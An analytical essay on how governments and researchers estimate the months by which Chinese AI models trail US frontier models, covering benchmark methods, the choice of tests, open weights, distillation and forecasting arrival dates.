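# Publishing estimates of when a rival will reach an AI capability

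## What these estimates are and who publishes them

Governments, AI developers and research groups publish estimates of how far a competitor trails the leaders in artificial intelligence, and sometimes of when it will catch up. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published one on 1 May 2026. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier, which included only models that American companies had already released (CAISI, 2026). CAISI noted that the gap would have been about two months based on DeepSeek's own published test results.

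People use estimates like these to argue about policy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, holds that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead China. Zilan Qian discusses that argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats that line as the case against slowing down.

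### Four claims that sound alike

A rival is the state or developer whose progress a competitor is estimating. "China is eight months behind" can be read as any of four different claims about a rival.

CAISI's figure is a present lag, meaning the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the rival reaching the same level. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The figure compares models already released and doesn't predict when a future event will happen.

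A full arrival forecast gives the probability that a rival will reach a stated capability by a stated date. Such forecasts are rare for AI. 80,000 Hours reports an expectation that China will match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised national security concerns, "within months", but gives no probability or exact date by which to check it. US intelligence agencies are more exact about missiles. Their *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, projects that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. This projection includes a quantity and a year to check, but still no probability.

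Judgments of intention concern what the rival wants or plans. The same agencies assess that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Such judgments can go out of date faster than judgments of capability, because a government can change its plans quickly but needs years to build a missile force. ODNI separates the two in a passage on Iran, estimating when Iran could build an intercontinental missile but leaving open whether it would. Before the US strikes of 2026, Iran had space-launch vehicles that it could use to develop such a missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so".

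The remaining claim is about how fast a rival will put a capability to military use. The Cipher Brief (2026), a national-security publication, argued that a lead of a few months means almost nothing in war, because armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official whom it interviewed, thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. This is plausible, but neither the article nor Estes gives a measurement of how long American or Chinese forces take to do this, and the article's adoption figures come from the civilian economy.

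Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A rival might trail by eight months, intend to lead by 2030, have a poor chance of succeeding, and still get its existing models into military units sooner than the leader does. Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who works on Chinese AI, thinks people in American debates habitually confuse such claims, "mistaking ambitions as achievements, resources as useful capabilities". Qian attributes much of the confusion to foreign readers taking goals stated in Chinese policy documents for descriptions of the present.

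### Intelligence estimates, measurements and remarks

An intelligence estimate is a judgment about something analysts cannot observe directly. They work from partial and sometimes deceptive evidence, for readers who have to act before better evidence arrives. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a particular question. NIEs are normally classified.

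Senior policymakers or members of Congress usually request a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). A national intelligence officer, one of the senior specialists on the National Intelligence Council, then writes terms of reference that set the questions and assign the drafting. After analysts write a first draft, representatives of the agencies with a stake in the subject review it line by line, argue over how strongly the evidence supports its conclusions, and record a dissent where an agency does not accept the common view. The heads of the agencies approve the result at a meeting chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. The process commonly takes months. If the government later releases any of the estimate, it usually releases the key judgments, which are the summary conclusions at the front.

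The Annual Threat Assessment is a more modest document. It is an unclassified report that Congress requires, covering topics from fentanyl to satellites, and ODNI describes its main horizon as the next year. The National Intelligence Council prepares it with all the intelligence agencies and offers policymakers further detail in a classified setting. HSToday's *U.S. Intelligence Puts Quantum on Par with AI, Expands Threat Definition* describes it as a consensus of eighteen agencies in about thirty pages, a format that leaves little room to show how anyone reached a judgment.

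CAISI, by contrast, ran DeepSeek's model itself on nine sets of test questions. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so a developer cannot have trained on them. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own reported scores to check that it had set the model up properly, and it published its settings. Another laboratory could repeat much of this. The eight-month figure is partly an inference, because converting scores into months requires a statistical model, but outsiders can inspect that inference. The tests are narrower in scope, and have no bearing on what Beijing intends or on models that Chinese companies have not released.

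Listeners can't see any review like the agencies' or working like the laboratory's behind an official's remark. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was willing to talk about AI "because we are in the lead", but he gave no measure or date. He may have read a classified estimate, but the public has no way to tell. Officials do sometimes speak for the agencies, and they tend to say so when they do. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI on 2026 Annual Threat*, Gabbard (2026) told the Senate Intelligence Committee as Director of National Intelligence that she was conveying the agencies' assessment and not her personal views.

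### What the March 2026 assessment contains on China and AI

ODNI released the assessment on 18 March 2026, with an information cut-off of 14 March. The section on AI is little more than a page long and appears under the heading of technological challenges. The agencies describe AI as a defining technology of the century and note that combatants have already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They say the United States leads in AI innovation, including advanced chip design, but warn that other powers' progress is challenging American economic and security advantages.

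They judge that China is the most capable competitor and that it "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030". They add that China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, with a large talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships.

In the first of those sentences, 2030 is Beijing's target, as the American agencies understand it. They do not forecast that China will succeed, and they give no odds. Elsewhere in the document they freely use words such as "probably" and "almost certainly", for instance on whether China will keep improving its missiles and counterspace weapons, but the AI sentence has no such qualifier. They also give no test for what "global AI leader" would mean. For quantum computing, ODNI does name a threshold, a machine able to break the encryption now in use, and states that no country has built one.

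Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three years of these assessments and finds AI far more prominent in the latest, but the 2025 edition already described a Chinese national strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030". A forecast would have needed fresh work after a year of new models, but 2030 is China's own target and stays the same until China changes it. In her spoken statement, Gabbard kept the judgment that China is the most capable competitor but left out 2030, so a senator who only listened heard a ranking with no date.

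### Who publishes, and what each can see

The two governments' testers, the intelligence agencies, and research groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks the capabilities of released models, regularly publish these estimates. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Epoch as putting the gap between GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months.

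| Publisher | Example | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind | Released models, on public and held-out tests |
| Intelligence agencies | ODNI: China aims to lead in AI by 2030 | Open sources and secret reporting, which readers cannot check |
| Developers | DeepSeek: test scores that put V4 Pro about two months behind, on CAISI's reading | Their own unreleased models; a rival's only from outside |
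| Independent researchers | Epoch AI: six to seven months | Released models and published scores |
| Politicians | David Sacks: six to nine months | Briefings, perhaps secret; the public sees no working |

The rival's side also publishes estimates. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Readers can't convert that percentage into months without knowing how quickly the leader's scores are rising. The figure also sounds very small, which suits a newspaper owned by the Chinese state.

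Government testers know more about their own side's models than about a rival's. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested closed US models with the system-level safeguards off, to find the most those models could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. Chinese developers can test their own unreleased models, but outsiders have only a limited view of them. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, and that the real gap could therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American companies hold unreleased models too, so a hidden Chinese model does not by itself mean a narrower gap.

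Kimi K3 also shows how much two publishers' conclusions can differ within a week. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the commanding American lead gone because K3 had placed first, ahead of leading US models, in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). It also suggested that the eight-month lead CAISI had estimated might have collapsed. Six days later, the British and American testers reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Their results were preliminary and covered only cyber attack. Both sets of results can be right, because web design and network intrusion are different skills and the size of the gap depends on the task.

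### Open weights and distillation

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published its weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models this way. Writers often call such models "open source", though strictly that term also covers the training code and data. The leading American models are mostly closed, so customers send requests to the developer's servers and never have a copy of the model.

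Open weights make a model easier to evaluate. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud-based chips it chose itself, without needing DeepSeek's help. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for posting the weights, and could run only a selection of tests, which they attributed to the model's hosting setup. Once the weights are out, every company and government with the hardware can use the capability, so an estimate of how far open models trail is in effect an estimate of when nobody can withhold a capability any longer. UK AISI had put that lag at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The weights cannot show whether the developer has kept a better model unreleased.

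Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can train on that too, so hiding the reasoning works as a defence. Axios reported that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, with millions of exchanges. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on the practice, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic is an interested party, and the public can't verify its accusation because outsiders can't see the traffic to its servers.

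If a rival learns from the leader's released models, its lag depends partly on what the leader releases and when. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and thirteen to fourteen if it could not follow the United States closely. The second figure is much less trustworthy than the first because it describes a situation nobody has observed. But the reasoning behind it is sound and applies to much more than distillation. A follower can also copy efficiency gains that the leader has already proved, buy similar training data more cheaply, read the leader's blog posts or steal its secrets. The article calls all of this "drafting", a term from cycling. A forecast that carries today's lag forward therefore assumes, usually implicitly, that the leader will remain as easy to follow as it is now.

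An estimator has to decide whether to publish a figure that the rival will also read. Anyone who publishes then has to decide how to state which models count, how probable the judgment is, how good the evidence is, and the date of the latest evidence. When the estimate later changes, someone has to explain why. Within eleven weeks, Axios was doubting CAISI's estimate of eight months, and by late November 2026 Tom's Hardware was reporting that the gap might widen to nine. US intelligence agencies had already made much harder revisions to their estimates of Iraq's weapons and Iran's nuclear programme.

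## How a rival's lag is measured in months

CAISI based its eight-month estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on how well 35 models did on 16 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. It needed a way to combine results from tasks as different as an olympiad problem and a hacking exercise into one score, and a way to convert that score into time.

### From test answers to an ability score

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If two students take exams of different difficulty, their percentage scores aren't comparable. Item response theory avoids this problem by estimating every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the same set of answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

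It uses the simplest version, called the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The probability of success approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as it falls below. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so a cyber benchmark with 285 tasks doesn't outweigh a mathematics benchmark with 30 just because it has more tasks.

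The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. One number can therefore describe the gap between two models, but only under the strong assumption that the ratio is the same for a geometry problem as for a network intrusion. Real models are uneven across tasks. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks that CAISI reported for it and lost badly to it on others, yet the formula assigns V4 Pro a single ability.

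### The gap of May 2026, worked through

CAISI rescales the abilities to resemble chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260 ± 28, with margins at 95 percent confidence. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

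The gap in success rates that this ratio implies depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves a task 50 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro's rate is 10 percent, GPT-5.5's should be about 61 percent. If V4 Pro's rate is 90 percent, GPT-5.5's should be 99 percent, and the two look almost the same.

The raw scores make the gap look smaller. On the cyber benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of tasks and V4 Pro solved 32 percent, an odds ratio of about five to one. This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve easily with tasks that neither can solve, and averaging over them brings the two percentages closer together.

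On a chart of ability against release date, with a line for each country's best models, the vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points and the horizontal distance is the lag in months. A Chinese model's lag is the time between the date the American line reached the same level and the model's own release. V4 Pro is at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, so its lag is counted from about that date.

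If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the American frontier (released models only) gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about half a month. If GPT-5's score has the same margin, the two combine to about 40 points, or three weeks. Progress was probably uneven, though. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999, which implies a gain of about 33 points a month up to then and a much faster one afterwards. Even at the slower rate, 28 points equal less than a month, so chance variation in the test results can't account for the difference between an eight-month lag and a two-month lag.

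### When a score falls between two releases

New models come out every few weeks or months, so the best American score rises in steps, and a Chinese model's score nearly always falls between two of them. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to handle this. An analyst can match the Chinese model to the American model that scores just above it, which gives a later date and makes the lag too short, or to the one just below, which makes the lag too long. The third way is to fit a smooth line through each country's record-setting models and measure the lag between the lines.

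scaling01 tried all three on Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model of July 2026, with an unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined measure of ability that Epoch AI maintains. K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag was 4.4 months matched upwards, 5.3 months matched downwards and 6.1 months between the fitted lines. scaling01 prefers the lines because they favour neither side and show whether the gap is growing, but concedes that they would hide a sudden break in the trend.

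CAISI both names GPT-5 as the nearest match to V4 Pro and finds that the fitted lines are roughly eight months apart. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model released in June, gives the rules for the lines. A frontier model is one with a higher fitted ability than any earlier model from the same country. The lines start at OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason step by step before answering. Starting there is sensible because the pace changed. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

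All of these figures look backwards, and how long the rival will take to reach today's leader is a matter for forecasting.

### Why DeepSeek's tests imply two months and CAISI's eight

K3's lag varied by less than two months across those three methods. A measured lag depends much more on which tests are used, as CAISI's own results for V4 Pro show.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
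| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

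V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the first six tests but trails it by 33 points or more on the last three, none of which appear in DeepSeek's technical report. Without those three, V4 Pro looks a couple of months behind, even though nobody misreported a score. The mathematics tests could hardly have revealed a gap, since every model in the table scores above 90 percent on them.

K3's measured lag also depended on which tests were used. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8, a newer Anthropic model, on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools) and that none tested cyber skills. The firm Artificial Analysis compiles an index that gives 58 percent of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems. K3's lag was only 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index, compared with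 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI score the same day.

Two findings from SPAR (2026), a research programme, suggest that the disagreement over V4 Pro comes more from the choice of tests than from Chinese developers inflating their scores. SPAR compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' self-reported results averaged 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories. Inflation that is equal on both sides largely cancels out in a comparison. SPAR also found that the measured gap between the countries varies nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

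### Can anyone check CAISI's tests?

Critics have also objected to CAISI's selection. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and compared CAISI's chart, which showed the gap widening, with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. CAISI does belong to a department whose secretary had earlier used its results to declare that American AI dominates. But the index is weak evidence against CAISI because it leans heavily towards the kinds of task on which Chinese models do best.

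A more serious complaint is that outsiders can't inspect undisclosed tests, so they can't tell whether the questions are fair or whether a bug in the setup lowered V4 Pro's score. The reply is that secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, and that CAISI committed to its suite of tests in advance, so it did not pick them after seeing which ones V4 Pro failed.

The complaint also applies to only part of the evidence. Of the three benchmarks that produce most of the gap, only PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another language, is CAISI's own secret test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is independent of the government, made ARC-AGI-2. The cyber benchmark is public and draws on challenges from an Arizona State University platform. A sceptic could rerun the cyber tests, on which V4 Pro did worst of all. However, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the cyber tasks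 and estimated the full score of 32 percent with its statistical model.

Fixing the suite in advance is only a limited safeguard, because readers have to take CAISI's word that it did so, and CAISI already knew in which fields DeepSeek was weakest. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, found the largest gap in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. (That evaluation used 19 benchmarks and gave results as percentages, not as a lag in months.) An agency that wanted a large gap could have chosen its domains accordingly and then committed to them. Still, a government has good reasons to care about hacking and software whatever the result, and V4 Pro is nearly level in two of CAISI's five equally weighted domains. On balance, CAISI's eight-month figure is better evidence about general ability than DeepSeek's two-month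 figure, because it includes hard tests that DeepSeek left out and keeps the ones on which V4 Pro does well.

The measured lag also depends on how the models are run, even once the questions are settled. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with a short prompt that Z.ai, the model's developer, had supplied, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also gives every model the same token budget (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and customers pay per token), but the same number of tokens can cost more with one model than with another. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, so a user could buy about seventy attempts by V4 Pro for the price of one by Opus. That would shorten the lag on tasks where it is easy to tell when an attempt has worked. scaling01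 argues the opposite for K3, saying that Chinese models look closer than they are because the indexes don't account for how many tokens and how much computing power a model needs.

### CAISI, AISI and Epoch compared

The British institute published its own measurement in July 2026, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI maintains a comparison of the two countries, and separate ones of open-weight and closed models. These are the lags that the three organisations have published:

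| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, five domains | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, four domains | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, cyber | about 4 |
| AISI, internal tests | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 with closed ones, cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 |
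| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese with best US model, day by day | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight with best closed models | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models | 4 on average |

China seems to have gained two months between CAISI's May and July reports, probably in part because the tests changed. (CAISI named only the matching models, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so the figures in months come from subtracting dates.) The July report dropped the abstract reasoning domain, including ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's three bad results, and added a cyber benchmark called ExploitBench. On the eight benchmarks for which CAISI reported both models' scores, GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro by about seven points in cyber. On the other seven, the two were less than three points apart,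 with V4 Pro ahead on two. That is a small improvement, given that GLM-5.2's American match is four months newer than V4 Pro's.

AISI's comparison over time is more reliable because it used a fixed set of 70 short tasks, chosen to allow comparison with older models. The tasks range from those a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to those that usually require more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI reran the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with a budget twenty times larger, both models still matched the same older models.

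AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step without help. The main range is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On it, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on this test is more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or struggles with long tasks. It also thinks it slightly underrated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. A month earlier, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, had put the lag of open models at perhaps five to seven months,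 according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long it has been since the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one ECI point as equal. The gap grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out and shrinks it. CAISI and AISI measure the gap just after a strong Chinese model comes out, when it is smallest, so Epoch's average is likely to be longer. The longest gap Epoch found, 14 months, was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

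Epoch's margins are also wider than CAISI's. Epoch gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. At 14 points a year, that interval spans more than five months, while CAISI's margin for V4 Pro is two or three weeks either way. Epoch's statistical model uses one score per benchmark and CAISI's uses results on individual tasks, so CAISI has far more data to fit. But CAISI's margin covers only chance variation within the suite it chose, and a different suite could change the estimate by months.

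The broad measurements put the best Chinese models several months behind, most often four to eight. Reputable sources disagree about whether China is catching up. CAISI's May chart showed the gap widening, AISI found it narrowing in cyber, and Artificial Analysis found it steady.

### Months and amounts of ability

The same lag in months can also represent different amounts of ability. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models trailed by four months and 8 ECI points on average in early 2026, and compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. Both figures can be right because the frontier moves in jumps. When a new closed model far surpasses the best open one, the gap in points widens immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes.

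The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and adds that this is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". Estimates of how quickly models take on longer tasks illustrate this. In late 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AISI found that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rival eight months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader's. scaling01 puts the current doubling time for software tasks at about four months, and at that pace a rival only four months behind can also handle tasks half as long as the leader's. The lag would have halved while the capability gap stayed the same, so it would help to publish the gap in points or odds next to any lag.

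### Which models count

CAISI's charts can include only released Chinese models, but its wording about American models has changed. CAISI captioned the May chart as a comparison of the two countries' most capable "publicly released" models. The July caption omits "publicly released", and the July results include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April through a restricted programme. CAISI doesn't explain the change.

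Including Mythos Preview doesn't affect the match with GPT-5.2, because American models still passed GLM-5.2's level in December 2025, and scaling01 makes the same point about K3. The fitted lines are more sensitive, since one very high score near the end tilts the American line upwards. Including the restricted model also means that the American line shows some of what developers have built but not put on general sale, while the Chinese line still shows only what anyone can download. A reader who compares the May and July charts might therefore mistake a change in which models are counted for a change in how far behind the Chinese models are.

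Release dates are a rough guide to when a developer first had a capability. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 thinks American laboratories test models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones before release, and that this could add a month to the true lag. No outsider has good data on how long Chinese companies wait before releasing their models.

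A developer can also release a model with part of its ability held back. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), the company improved the model's coding, financial research and 3D design but deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If that is true, a cyber test of K3.1 Pro measures only the ability Moonshot chose to release, and a lag calculated from it would overstate how far behind the company is. The joint British and American tests of the earlier model, K3, can't show whether Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro.

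### Readings from autumn 2026

Published estimates of the lag for the autumn still range from about three months to the six to seven months Epoch gave for GLM 5.3. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a Mozilla estimate in September.

The shortest lag reported for K3.1 Pro comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), a brief news item from early December. It reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days on Progress Index v1, but trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. A week earlier, Tom's Hardware had reported a much larger gap after an index revision, with K3.1 Pro at 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.

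Those point gaps don't give a lag by themselves. Converting 18 points into months requires the date when an American model first scored 47 under the revised rules, which means rescoring the older models too. The 93 days are a measure of time, but they rest on a single index in a thin report, and a model's lag can vary by index. K3 was six weeks behind on one and five months behind on another. CAISI's suite would be a better test of K3.1 Pro, provided that CAISI kept the July benchmarks and scored the cyber domain separately.

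## How a lag becomes a forecast date

To forecast when a rival will reach a capability, an analyst adds a lag to the date the leader reached it. On stage on 5 May 2026, for example, Dario Amodei guessed that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" Anthropic's Mythos (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). He concluded that companies had roughly that long to fix the tens of thousands of software flaws Mythos had found.

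A more careful forecast takes four steps. The forecaster chooses a capability threshold, an observable test result that counts as having the capability, and finds the date the leader first passed it. Adding past lags to that date gives a range of dates for the rival. The forecaster then shifts or widens the range to allow for anything likely to make the next lag different from earlier ones, such as new chip controls.

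### Choosing a threshold and a starting date

"Matching the best American models" is a poor threshold because those models keep improving. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because American companies had released newer models.

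A fixed test works better. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. From this result, a forecaster could set the threshold at one complete run in ten, three in ten, or an average of 22 steps. The forecaster needs to choose the threshold and fix the test conditions before the rival's results come in. For instance, AISI stops each run at 100 million tokens, and a model with a larger budget might get further. The simulated network also has no active defenders, so finishing the test shows only that a model can attack a weakly defended network.

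The starting date could be Mythos Preview's launch in April or its first use inside Anthropic in February. April is the better choice because Epoch AI and AISI both measure lags from one release to another. Adding such a lag to a release date forecasts when a Chinese developer will release a matching model. Adding it to the February date would make every forecast six weeks too early.

### Adding the past lags

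Epoch found that the best Chinese models lagged the best American ones by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Adding those lags to April 2026 gives a date between August 2026 and June 2027 for a Chinese model to catch up, and the average gives November 2026. AISI's lags for open-weight models on cyber tasks give ranges that end earlier. Its most recent figure, 4 to 7 months, gives August to November 2026, and its figure for most of 2025, 6 to 10 months, gives October 2026 to February 2027.

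AISI measured the relevant skill, while Epoch measured general ability. Epoch's wider range is still the safer starting point, because AISI cautions that its lags do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. Those jumps, by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were among the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If a leader reaches a capability six months ahead of its own trend, a rival that keeps to its usual pace will need six extra months to catch up, but a rival that can copy whatever caused the jump won't need the extra time.

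The forecaster also shouldn't treat the shortest and longest past lags as firm limits. Epoch takes a reading for every day, so the long wait for a Chinese match to GPT-4 supplies hundreds of readings but is only one case of catching up. If there were nine separate cases and a tenth followed the same pattern, its lag would be equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking from shortest to longest. Two of those places, first and last, lie outside the range of the original nine, so the chance of falling outside that range is 20 percent. With n past cases, it is 2/(n + 1). A forecast of August 2026 to June 2027 should therefore leave some probability for earlier and later dates.

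Time without a match is evidence too. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the ten months between the shortest and longest lags, 10 percent to each. If eight months pass without a match, the four months already used up drop out, and each of the remaining six now carries about 17 percent. (Epoch's average suggests that a real forecast should put more weight on the early months than this.)

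### Did Kimi K3 beat the forecast?

Kimi K3 came out about three weeks before the forecast range began. Whether it beat the forecast depends on the threshold applied to the results that UK AISI and CAISI published in July.

| Threshold | US result | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Forecast of August 2026 to June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete run in ten | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Beaten by about three weeks |
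| Three complete runs in ten | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Open |
| Average of 22 steps out of 32 | Mythos Preview: 22 | 17 | Open |
| Full code execution on 20 of 41 exploit tasks | Leading models: 20 on average | 0 | Open |

Ten attempts are too few to settle how reliable K3 is. A model that finished the attack 30 percent of the time would complete at most one of ten attempts about 15 percent of the time, so the complete runs alone can't rule out that K3 matches Mythos Preview. K3's lower average of 17 steps makes a match less likely.

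The exploit test result is less uncertain. The test measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with full code execution as the most severe outcome. A model that could achieve full code execution on more than about 7 percent of such tasks would very probably have done so at least once in 41. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, so refusals don't explain the result. However, the forecast range applies only loosely to this threshold because it starts from the date of a different achievement. A proper forecast would need the date an American model first reached 20 of 41.

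A forecaster who had used Epoch's seven-month average lag as a deadline would have predicted November 2026. If the threshold is an average of 22 steps, that forecast was wrong unless a Chinese model newer than K3 reached it by then. This remains possible because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came out after the July assessment.

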